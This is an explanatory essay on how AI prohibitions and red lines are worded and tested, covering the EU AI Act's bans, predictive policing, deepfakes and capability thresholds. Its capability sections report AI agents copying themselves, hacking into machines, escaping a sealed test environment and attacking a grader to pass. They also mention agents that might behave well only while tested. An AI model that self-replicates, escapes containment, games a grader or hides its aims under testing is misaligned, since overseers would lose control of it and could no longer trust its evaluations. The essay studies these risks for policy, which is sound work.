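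The best evidence for the software is a set of randomised field trials that George Mohler and colleagues published in 2015. In Los Angeles, patrols guided by the PredPol model reduced crime by about 7%, while patrols guided by police analysts had no significant effect. Some of the researchers had founded the company behind the model, so an independent replication would be very useful. The evidence for hot-spot patrols in general is stronger. Dozens of controlled studies have found that extra policing of small high-crime areas usually reduces crime there without simply moving it nearby. Police can find many of those areas with an ordinary map, so these studies are better evidence for the patrols than for the software.

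Person-based scores have done badly in recent checks. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026) reports that officials in Bristol shut down two of the risk models after years of use because the scores were inaccurate and "not fit for operational use". The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year, and that an investigation found it misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases. The justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it. The European Commission had cited OxRec in its guidance on the AI Act as an example of the opportunities that crime prediction offers.

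### Article 5(1)(d), phrase by phrase

The EU's ban covers forecasts about people but not about places. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits selling or using an AI system to assess the risk that a natural person will commit a criminal offence, "based solely on" profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain how each part of that wording narrows the ban.

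A "natural person" is a human being, so the ban does not normally cover software that looks for fraud by companies. It also does not cover maps that predict where crime is likely, unless the forecast for an area is used to score someone who lives there.

The ban applies only to the risk of a "criminal offence", which excludes administrative offences such as minor traffic violations. Countries draw that line differently, though the EU's Court of Justice can overrule them. The ban also generally doesn't cover a shop or bank that profiles customers to protect its own business, unless it is acting for the police or has a legal duty to look for particular crimes.

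"Profiling" means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone. The Act's examples of characteristics include nationality, address, number of children, level of debt and type of car. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "solely". An assessment that uses anything else may be legal, so a developer could try to escape the ban by adding one harmless variable. The Commission says any additional element must be "real, substantial and meaningful". This rules out the crudest evasion, but regulators and courts must still decide case by case how much is enough.

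Finally, the ban does not apply when the system supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. In one of the Commission's examples, police know that two suspects have discussed buying guns on the dark web, and use AI to combine number-plate records with forecasts about places. In another, a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial uses a tool that considers age group, income and employment. But police may not use AI to predict who will become a terrorist from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The inputs in these last two cases are similar, but the judge is assessing someone already accused of a particular crime.

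### Three invented systems

Consider a map of burglary risk, a score calculated from past arrests alone, and the same score with an officer reviewing it.

The map is legal under the guidelines, which give a very similar system as an example. This is the clearest of the three cases, although the research on feedback loops applies mainly to place-based systems.

The score is probably banned. It evaluates people automatically from their personal data, and the police would run it on everyone with an arrest record, including people whom nobody suspects of anything new. The guidelines also list past criminal behaviour, alongside profiling, among the things that a risk assessment cannot legally rely on alone. But in an example about releasing prisoners early, they accept facts about past offences as objective. A conviction might count as such a fact. An arrest is weaker evidence of an offence, because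 it shows only that the police suspected someone, perhaps because they were already watching the street where they made the arrest.

Having an officer review the score does not automatically make it legal. The officer's assessment must "already" rest on facts about a crime, so an officer who sees only the score and the list of arrests cannot make it legal by signing off. If the officer has a witness who saw the person leaving a burgled house, the score may support the investigation. Even then, the officer's review has to be genuine. The human rights group Liberty warned in a report that officers may hesitate to overrule a high score for fear of being blamed for a later crime, according to the Law Gazette.

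The same software can therefore be legal in one investigation and banned in another, depending on evidence that its developer never sees. The Commission says only that its examples of banned systems "may be assumed" or are "likely" to be prohibited, and its guidelines are not binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur points out.

### Wider definitions in Santa Cruz and Britain

Santa Cruz avoided the problem of "solely" by banning almost all predictive policing. The city's police stopped using predictive software in 2017, when a new chief took over, according to the public broadcaster KQED. In June 2020 the city council unanimously passed the ban, the first by an American city, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020).

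The city's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2020) defines predictive policing technology as any software that forecasts "information or trends about crime", whether past or future, such as where and how often crime happens. Read literally, this covers a spreadsheet that projects next summer's burglaries from the last five years. The council can approve a technology only if it finds that the technology protects civil rights, will not perpetuate bias and meets peer-reviewed scientific standards, and few spreadsheets have been peer-reviewed. Sight Magazine reported that PredPol, which had its headquarters in the city, supported the condition on bias.

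Berry proposed a ban for England and Wales that was narrower than the one in Santa Cruz but wider than the EU's. Her amendment, sponsored by eight other MPs, would have stopped police from predicting offences by profiling people or by assessing their characteristics, location or past criminal behaviour. The text quoted in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing* does not include the word "solely".

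The table applies all three definitions to the invented systems and to the spreadsheet.

| System | Article 5(1)(d) | Santa Cruz | Berry's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of burglary risk | Allowed | Banned without council approval | Unclear |
| Score from past arrests alone | Probably banned | Banned without council approval | Banned |
| Same score, reviewed by an officer with no other evidence | Probably banned | Banned without council approval | Banned |
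| Same score, supporting an officer who already has evidence | Allowed as high-risk | Banned without council approval | Probably banned |
| Spreadsheet projecting next summer's burglaries | Allowed | Banned without council approval | Probably allowed |

It is unclear whether Berry's amendment covers the map, because the amendment mentions the past behaviour of "groups" of people. A list of burglaries on one street might or might not count as a group's past behaviour.

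The definition also affects how common predictive policing appears. Amnesty International found that at least 33 British police forces had used it, 32 of them for places and 11 for people. If Britain adopted the EU's definition, the ban could apply to the tools of 11 forces at most. Amnesty's count includes "hotspot mapping", which every force in Wales confirmed using, according to Amnesty International UK's *Wales police secrecy attempting predict crime racist profiling communities*. Some hotspot maps do little more than show where crimes have already happened. Amnesty has a reason to include them, since a simple map can send officers back to the same streets just as a complicated model can. But a ban that covered them would stop police from using the kind of map that hot-spot patrols rely on.

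Liberty once wanted police to stop using both predictive maps and individual risk scores. Its 2026 petition, *Demand Limits on Police AI*, instead asks for independent testing of every police AI system and a ban on any found to be unsafe or discriminatory. *AI in policing*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, proposes a central body to set mandatory standards. If rules cover all police AI, nobody has to decide which tools are "predictive", though someone still has to decide what counts as unsafe.

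The British government has put £4 million into a live map that would forecast theft, knife crime and other offences across England and Wales by 2030, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI*. The same article describes a proposal to identify the 1,000 most dangerous men. The EU's ban would not cover the map, and would cover the list of men only if the police drew it up solely from profiles.

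### New names for the same software

A ban that relied on product names would soon stop working. Gizmodo noted that PredPol became Geolitica in 2021 and promoted its "data-driven strategies". Avon and Somerset Police's *Data science* describes the force's models as a way to predict "future demand" and to offer early support to people at risk. That description may be accurate for some of them. A forecast of how many officers a town needs on Saturday night is useful and doesn't threaten anyone's liberty. But a forecast of "demand" from a particular address can be much the same as a forecast of crime there.

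Police forces are also poor judges of which of their own tools are controversial. Avon and Somerset Police had an ethics group to review its AI systems, but a 2023 records request showed that the group had never met, because the force had not identified a model that raised potential ethical issues.

Lawmakers could define the prohibited decision instead of the software. A law might forbid police from stopping or searching someone because of a forecast unless they had evidence linking that person to a particular offence. It would apply whether the forecast came from a neural network or a spreadsheet, and whatever the product was called. Police could keep using crime maps, though developers could also keep selling scoring software.

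Such a rule is weak because officers can give another reason for a stop. In September 2026, Techdirt's *Predictive policing* relayed a report by the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity to choose drivers who might be worth searching. The units passed the information to local police, who pulled over people not suspected of any specific crime. Techdirt describes these stops as pretextual, so the record of each one might mention only a traffic violation.

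## How hard it is to define a dangerous capability

The EU's ban on predictive policing depends heavily on the word "solely". The wording of a capability red line matters just as much, but the line also needs a test, because nobody can tell what a model can do by reading its files. Drafters must choose something measurable to stand in for the danger, then set the threshold at which the line counts as crossed.

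### Self-replication

In the World Economic Forum article, this red line is that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". The Beijing scientists' version circulates in two forms, and *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes both. One is a red line on behaviour: no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The other is a red line on capability, because it requires that no system "be able to" do so without human approval and assistance.

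Neither version defines a copy. A single command can duplicate a model's file, but this produces only an inactive file on a disk. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai therefore required a live copy that could keep running without the original. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they reported that systems built on two freely downloadable models, from Meta and Alibaba, did this in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively.

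The Fudan team then tested 32 systems ten times each, and 11 of them replicated themselves without human intervention (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). A model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), which can run on a personal computer, succeeded in 10% of trials, and one with 123 billion succeeded in 70%.

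OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the opposite conclusion about their own models, which ranked well above those Fudan tested on public leaderboards. They had tested separate skills that replication requires and found that the models managed only a few. The UK's AISI took the same approach in RepliBench (2025), whose 86 tasks in 20 families cover obtaining money and computing power, taking a model's files from its developer, running them elsewhere and keeping them running. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families. AISI concluded that no model yet posed a credible threat of replicating itself, partly because the models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that lasted.

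The two teams disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Fudan tested systems that already had access to their own files and to the device they had to copy themselves to. AISI asked whether systems could copy themselves in the outside world, where developers protect those files and cloud companies check who is paying. Fudan also mainly chose downloadable models, because a copy that relied on OpenAI's servers would stop working if OpenAI switched them off.

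Whether a model is judged to have a dangerous capability also depends on how the test is scored. RepliBench counted a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded, so a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of passing. This scoring makes sense for a danger that needs to happen only once. But passing each task separately does not mean that a model can do the whole job. If replication took four independent steps and a model succeeded at each half the time, it would complete all four in about 6% of attempts.

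Models have improved quickly since then. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put success on its replication tests at 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that models had met a stricter definition, under which an agent must also break into the target computer before copying itself there and starting the copy. Earlier researchers had either given the agent access to the target or studied hacking separately. Escaping from a developer that guards the model's files is harder still. When Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of a sealed test environment, it did not take its own files with it.

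A ban based on Fudan's definition would cover models that people have had on their own computers since 2024. The stricter definition would exclude many of those models, but it would not apply until a model could already hack its way onto other machines. Both definitions also need an exception for ordinary work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a test in which an agent has to keep an AI service running as demand changes, which can legitimately involve starting more copies. A rule against "unauthorised" copying would allow this, but a model's legality would then depend on what its owner had permitted as well as on what it could do.

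No threshold for replication has become standard. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework treated replication as a critical risk, but the company's 2025 revision moved it to a list of research topics without thresholds. Any threshold would also have to specify the software that gives the model tools and prompts it to plan. Pan and colleagues complain that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not publish enough about their software for anyone to repeat the tests. The tasks and code for *SOCK* (2025), another replication benchmark, are public.

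### Help with weapons

The World Economic Forum article proposes that AI systems must not facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction "by malicious actors". A chemistry textbook facilitates it too, so researchers try to measure uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed with AI than without it:

uplift = (success rate with AI) − (success rate without AI)

To estimate how much an AI model would help people carry out a dangerous task, researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups, give only one group the model, and set both groups a harmless task that resembles part of the dangerous one.

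Suppose 2 of 20 people succeed without AI and 5 of 20 succeed with it. The measured uplift is 15 percentage points, but that is a difference of only three people and could be due to chance. The table shows how the usual 95% margin of error shrinks as the groups grow, if the success rates stay the same. All the numbers are invented.

| People in each group | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Measured uplift | Plausible range |
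|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 15 points | −8 to +38 points |
| 200 | 20 | 50 | 15 points | +8 to +22 points |
| 2,000 | 200 | 500 | 15 points | +13 to +17 points |

If the law set the threshold at 10 points, the first trial could not show whether the model helped at all. The second would show that it helped, but not that it had crossed the threshold. Only the third would show whether it had, but that trial would need 4,000 volunteers, and the developer might well have replaced the model by the time it finished.

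Real trials have had this problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes one in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stand in for some of the work of making a virus. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. By the method used in the table, this result is consistent with AI changing the completion rate by anything from a drop of 9 percentage points to a gain of 6. The people with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that people with a model were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

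Novices gained far more when they worked only at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with internet access alone. The most likely explanation is that laboratory work takes manual skill, which a chatbot can describe but can't provide. Both trials used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so neither is strong evidence about the models of December 2026.

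Companies also run smaller trials. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those with the model scored 63%, each with a margin of roughly 13 points. A score for a written plan is a weaker measure than success in a laboratory. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution.

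The companies' thresholds do not contain numbers. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its "High" level for biology at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's 2025 policy refers to the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use such weapons. Two honest evaluators could look at the same trial and disagree about whether the help was "meaningful" or "significant".

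OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Keeping that date fixed lets the comparison count gains that build up over several models. If the unassisted group could use last year's chatbot, each new model might add only a few points, and no model would ever cross the threshold even if the total help since 2021 had become enormous. The drawback is that testers cannot give volunteers the internet as it was in 2021.

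Biologists have dealt with a similar problem by listing dangerous experiments rather than measuring how much each would help an attacker. The US National Research Council's 2004 Fink Report named seven kinds of experiment that deserve review, such as making a vaccine ineffective. Jackson and colleagues call the framework that grew out of it the most technically mature attempt to use thresholds to govern research that could enable mass harm. A list of forbidden topics for AI models would be easier to apply than an uplift threshold, but it would cover facts that anyone can find in a library.

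### Power seeking

The Beijing statement says that no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". Researchers can define power quite precisely. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues treat it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Leaving out some details, an agent's power in a situation s is

power(s) = average over possible goals of the best result the agent could achieve from s

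Suppose there are three possible goals, each worth 1 if achieved and 0 if not. An agent that can still reach only one particular goal has a power of 1/3, while an agent that can reach any one of them has a power of 1. Money, computing power and staying switched on keep options open, so for many goals the best plan involves getting or keeping them.

The word "unduly" is hard to apply because, by this definition, even a good assistant gains power when it saves a backup. To judge whether a gain was undue, an inspector would have to know whether the agent needed the extra resources and whether its owner would have agreed.

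As with any behaviour red line, a single test can't show whether an AI system seeks power, because power seeking is a tendency rather than an ability. An agent that wanted power might behave well in tests to get it later.

*PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (Lee, 2026) proposes measuring a model's values instead of its capabilities. Lee gave seven models scenarios in which two values conflicted and used their choices to rank ten values. A model would cross the proposed red line if "Power" entered its top five. All seven models ranked it ninth or tenth.

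This gives a clear number, and anyone can repeat the measurement. But Lee based the thresholds on where the seven models already stood, so a model crossing one shows that it is unusual, not that it is dangerous. Lee acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the rankings predict what a model does when it can answer freely. A model that ranks power last in a questionnaire could still take over a server to finish a task, much as the agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face to get past a grading program.

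A narrower rule would forbid specific acts, such as obtaining money or computing power without permission, or resisting shutdown. Inspectors could look for these in an agent's records. The rule would miss an agent that gained influence by legal means, for example by making itself indispensable to the people who could switch it off.

### A single number for general ability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a yardstick that avoids naming any particular danger. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

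log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N

Lower is better, as two imaginary models show:

- Model A gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2 and its log-perplexity is 0.69.
- Model B gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4 and its log-perplexity is 1.39.

OpenAI measures log-perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These scores mean that the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

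Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability reaches about 50%. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross the first until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. "We must establish a stopping point," he said in an interview (quoted in The Rupture Brief, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). A week after the proposal, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

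With a general limit, nobody has to guess which dangerous ability will appear first, but the score does not show what a model can do. Pachocki admits not knowing which capabilities the next window will bring. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where the danger starts.

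Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 1/4. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 4. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. Several people replied that this is easy to correct, which is true if everyone also uses the same test text.

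The more serious problem is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't measure the effect of the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good answers. Mowshowitz notes that perplexity barely changed on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

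Anthropic's chief science officer made the same objection with figures on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own log-perplexity curve and compared several models' scores with an index of overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
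|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is 12 points more capable on this index.

Kaplan also objects that developers could shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test, and that a limit on the first stage would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks may be more dangerous. He would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki also wanted "other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. But a rule with several measures must specify what happens when one is over its limit and another is not.

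A commenter on Davidmanheim's post prefers limiting computing power instead, which would avoid the problem of tokens. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

### A threshold met by expectation

Companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and here OpenAI does use a number. Under its 2025 framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman AI researcher, or if it speeds up progress so that an improvement equal to a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months.

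Anthropic's threshold is met if the company either observes or expects a large enough acceleration. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

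A threshold based on expectation can apply before the danger arrives, but whether a company crosses it depends on the company's opinion as well as its models. A more sceptical company with identical models could have sincerely denied crossing it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking some firmer quantities: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. None of these quantities marks a point at which the acceleration becomes dangerous.

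### What AI researchers think of red lines

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 AI researchers they had invited to discuss red lines for automated AI research. Of the 25, 7 worked at leading AI companies, 4 had previously worked at one and 9 were academics. Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Even so, they were split on whether red lines were a good idea, and most favoured more transparency.

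The sample was small and not random, and people who agree to an hour's interview about an "intelligence explosion" may be unusually interested in it, so the interviews are better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how many hold each view. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments, which is milder than a prohibition. The split concerns only research automation, so it does not show what the same people would think of a red line on pathogens.

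A forecaster at a non-profit organisation objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. A rule against "uncontrolled self-improvement" describes the danger, but nobody can test for it. A rule that no model may score above 80% on a set of research tasks is easy to test, but a model that scores 85% could be harmless, and one that scores 75% could be dangerous because it is good at something the tasks leave out. Developers would also have a reason to keep the score down without making the model safer.

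Other laws also rely on imperfect measures of danger. Some people drive dangerously at 40 km/h and others safely at 140, but speed limits work because speed and danger are closely related and the relationship changes slowly. In AI, the relationship between test scores and danger changes with every new training method, as GPT-4.5 and o3 show. Lawmakers would have to revise an AI threshold far more often than a speed limit, and each revision would give companies another chance to argue for a looser threshold.

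Some interviewees objected to fixed thresholds for that reason. A researcher at a leading AI company expected any near-term limit to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because models might pass it without much happening. Another worried that a line would be drawn too early, blocking useful work, or too late to be of use. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a simple rule leaves little room for excuses.

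Five of the 25 clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked. They wanted companies to report how far they had automated their research and how they were using unreleased models. Reporting does not require anyone to decide in advance exactly where the danger begins. But it would not stop a company from building something dangerous, even if the company reported its plans accurately and on time.

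## Prohibitions that cover both a use and a capability

Lawmakers who cannot agree on a threshold for a dangerous capability can instead let developers release a capable system if its safeguards are good enough. The EU does this in its newest prohibition, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It forbids using AI for this purpose and also forbids developers to release some systems because of what they can do.

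### How the ban came about

In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, gained a picture-editing feature, and users flooded X with sexualised fake images of women and girls. Seck and Maier (2026) explain in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* why existing EU law was not enough. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, applies once someone shares an image on a platform, so it does not cover a separate app that makes the images. The AI Act required only a label on deepfakes. The code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models mentioned the risk but let developers choose whether to assess it.

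In May 2025, most governments at a European Commission consultation saw no need to add to the list of prohibited practices. A year later, after the Grok scandal, governments and the European Parliament agreed on the ban on AI nudifier apps. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, said that the EU had "drawn a red line", according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

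The European Parliament gave its approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. The count is poor evidence of support for the ban itself, because the same vote also postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

### What Article 5 now prohibits

The ban is in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added two points to Article 5(1) of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Only the face, voice or body has to be realistic, so the point covers a convincing nude of a politician even if the setting is the moon, but not a cartoon. It also excludes images that leave the intimate parts covered. Seck and Maier pointed out when the law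 was still a draft that this leaves out many of Grok's images, such as those of women in bikinis.

Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, even if it is wholly synthetic. Consent is irrelevant, but national law may provide a defence for people such as police investigators or testers checking that a system complies.

Article 5(1a) sets different conditions for deployers and providers. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency may use an unfiltered image generator for holiday posters, even if the provider broke the law by selling it. The agency is not at fault if the generator accidentally produces a nude, but it breaks the rule if it bypasses even a well-protected generator's safeguards to make a fake nude of an actress.

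Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, writes that the ban also binds private individuals. That seems to be a mistake, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Criminal law would have to deal with someone who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image. From 2027 an EU directive will make this a crime in every member state, but only if the person then makes the image accessible to the public, though some countries' own laws go further.

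A provider breaks the rule by selling a system, or putting it into service, if the system fails either of two tests:

- **Purpose test:** the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material.
- **Safeguards test:** the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

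The safeguards test resembles a capability red line, because a developer can fail it without wanting anyone to make a deepfake. But it applies only at release. According to the law's explanatory recitals, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability itself.

### Applying the ban to three systems

An undressing app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It fails the purpose test unless it can reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the photograph, and a tick-box for the user would hardly be reliable. Undressing apps are the easiest systems to classify, yet nine of the ten leading sites were still online on the day the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Britain has created criminal offences covering such tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying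 purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on them.

Suppose a general image generator refuses requests for nudes of real people and scans each picture before showing it. It passes the purpose test, but its developer can foresee that some users will try to get round these filters, so its legality depends on how well the filters work. An occasional failure does not make it illegal.

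The same generator without filters fails the safeguards test if users can upload a colleague's photograph and regularly get a nude back, even when the developer advertises it only for drawing landscapes. A generator that lacks the capability to draw realistic nudes passes without filters.

### What a tester would have to show

The law sets no numerical thresholds for "reproducible" or "adequate". The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

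"Reproducible" suggests that someone else could get the same result. Suppose one generator produces a prohibited image at random, once in every 1,000 attempts. Another produces one every time the request contains a particular phrase, and never otherwise. If one attempt in 1,000 includes the phrase, both generators have the same average failure rate. The second is much more dangerous, because once someone posts the phrase on a forum, anyone can use it. A good test would therefore count the attempts that produce a prohibited image and also repeat each of them.

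Testers also need to make many attempts. If they make n attempts and never get a prohibited image, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. The table applies this rule to a generator whose users make 10 million attempts.

| Test attempts, with no prohibited image | Highest plausible failure rate | Prohibited images from 10 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Up to 100,000 |
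| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Up to 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Up to 100 |

These limits hold only if testers try the same tricks as real users, who keep inventing new ones. Testers can comply with point (ba) by using photographs of adults who have consented.

Safeguards are adequate under the recitals if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The recitals list possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. This list helps developers, but it does not settle whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is low enough. The standard will also rise over time, so a filter that was adequate in 2026 might not be in 2028.

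Seck and Maier wanted providers to explain how their safeguards work and how effective they should be, in enough detail for outside technologists to check. Outside testers could also measure how often a filter blocks lawful images. A very strict filter might pass any test for deepfakes but make the generator useless for medical illustrations or virtual fitting rooms, which the recitals say the ban does not cover.

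The duty to correct misuse is easier to check, because an inspector can report a trick that enables misuse and test a week later whether it still works.

### Downloadable models

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and fix weaknesses. Someone who downloads the model can delete the filters, which leaves only the safeguards trained into the model.

While the law was still under negotiation, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, argued that whoever removes the safeguards should be liable, rather than the original developer. The final text is partly in line with this, because it does not require providers to guard against misuse that takes "significant technical modification". Retraining a model on thousands of nude photographs would presumably be significant, while deleting the one line of code that runs a filter might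 not be. A LoRA, a small add-on file that changes what an image model draws, is harder to classify, because making one takes some skill but using somebody else's takes little more than downloading it.

According to Alexandersson, the ban can apply to someone who modifies a model and offers the result as a finished system for digitally undressing people, and the Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not protect them. It is less clear whether the ban covers publishing a model's files, because Article 5 applies to AI systems and the files might not count as one on their own.

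In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the rules to cover both the misuse of downloadable models and the "gateway" sites that put links to undressing tools beside a named person's biography or portrait. They found 22 members of the European Parliament listed on such sites. The sites may escape the present ban because they supply links, not AI systems.

These rules give developers who plan to release a downloadable model a good reason to leave the ability out, for instance by training the model without sexual images. For such models, the safeguards test therefore works much like a capability red line.

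### Face scraping, autonomous weapons and manipulation

Article 5(1)(e) bans creating or expanding facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping. The ban depends on how the photographs were collected, so a database of the same faces built from volunteered photographs would be just as powerful but legal under this point. An inspector therefore has to trace where the pictures came from and can largely ignore what the software can do.

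Clearview AI, which European data protection authorities have fined for scraping, is the best-known company with such a database. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission's guidelines link the ban to scraping for biometric identification, so collecting faces to train an image generator would probably fall outside it. Read literally, the ban also does not cover someone who only searches a finished database, because searching neither creates nor expands it.

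A ban on lethal autonomous weapons prohibits a use that depends on what the system can do unaided. A 2023 directive from the US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Two drones could run almost identical software even if one waits for an officer to approve each target and the other fires immediately. The officer's approval is the safeguard, and an army could remove it with a software update. Approval can also become a formality, since an officer who approves 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each.

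A complete ban on autonomous weapons would cover some that many governments want to keep, such as ship defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross therefore recommended banning only those that target people or behave unpredictably, and restricting the rest. The AI Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because the EU leaves military uses of AI to its member states.

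The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because the ban depends on the effect on people, a persuasive chatbot could be legal when it talks them into exercising and illegal when it tricks them out of their savings.

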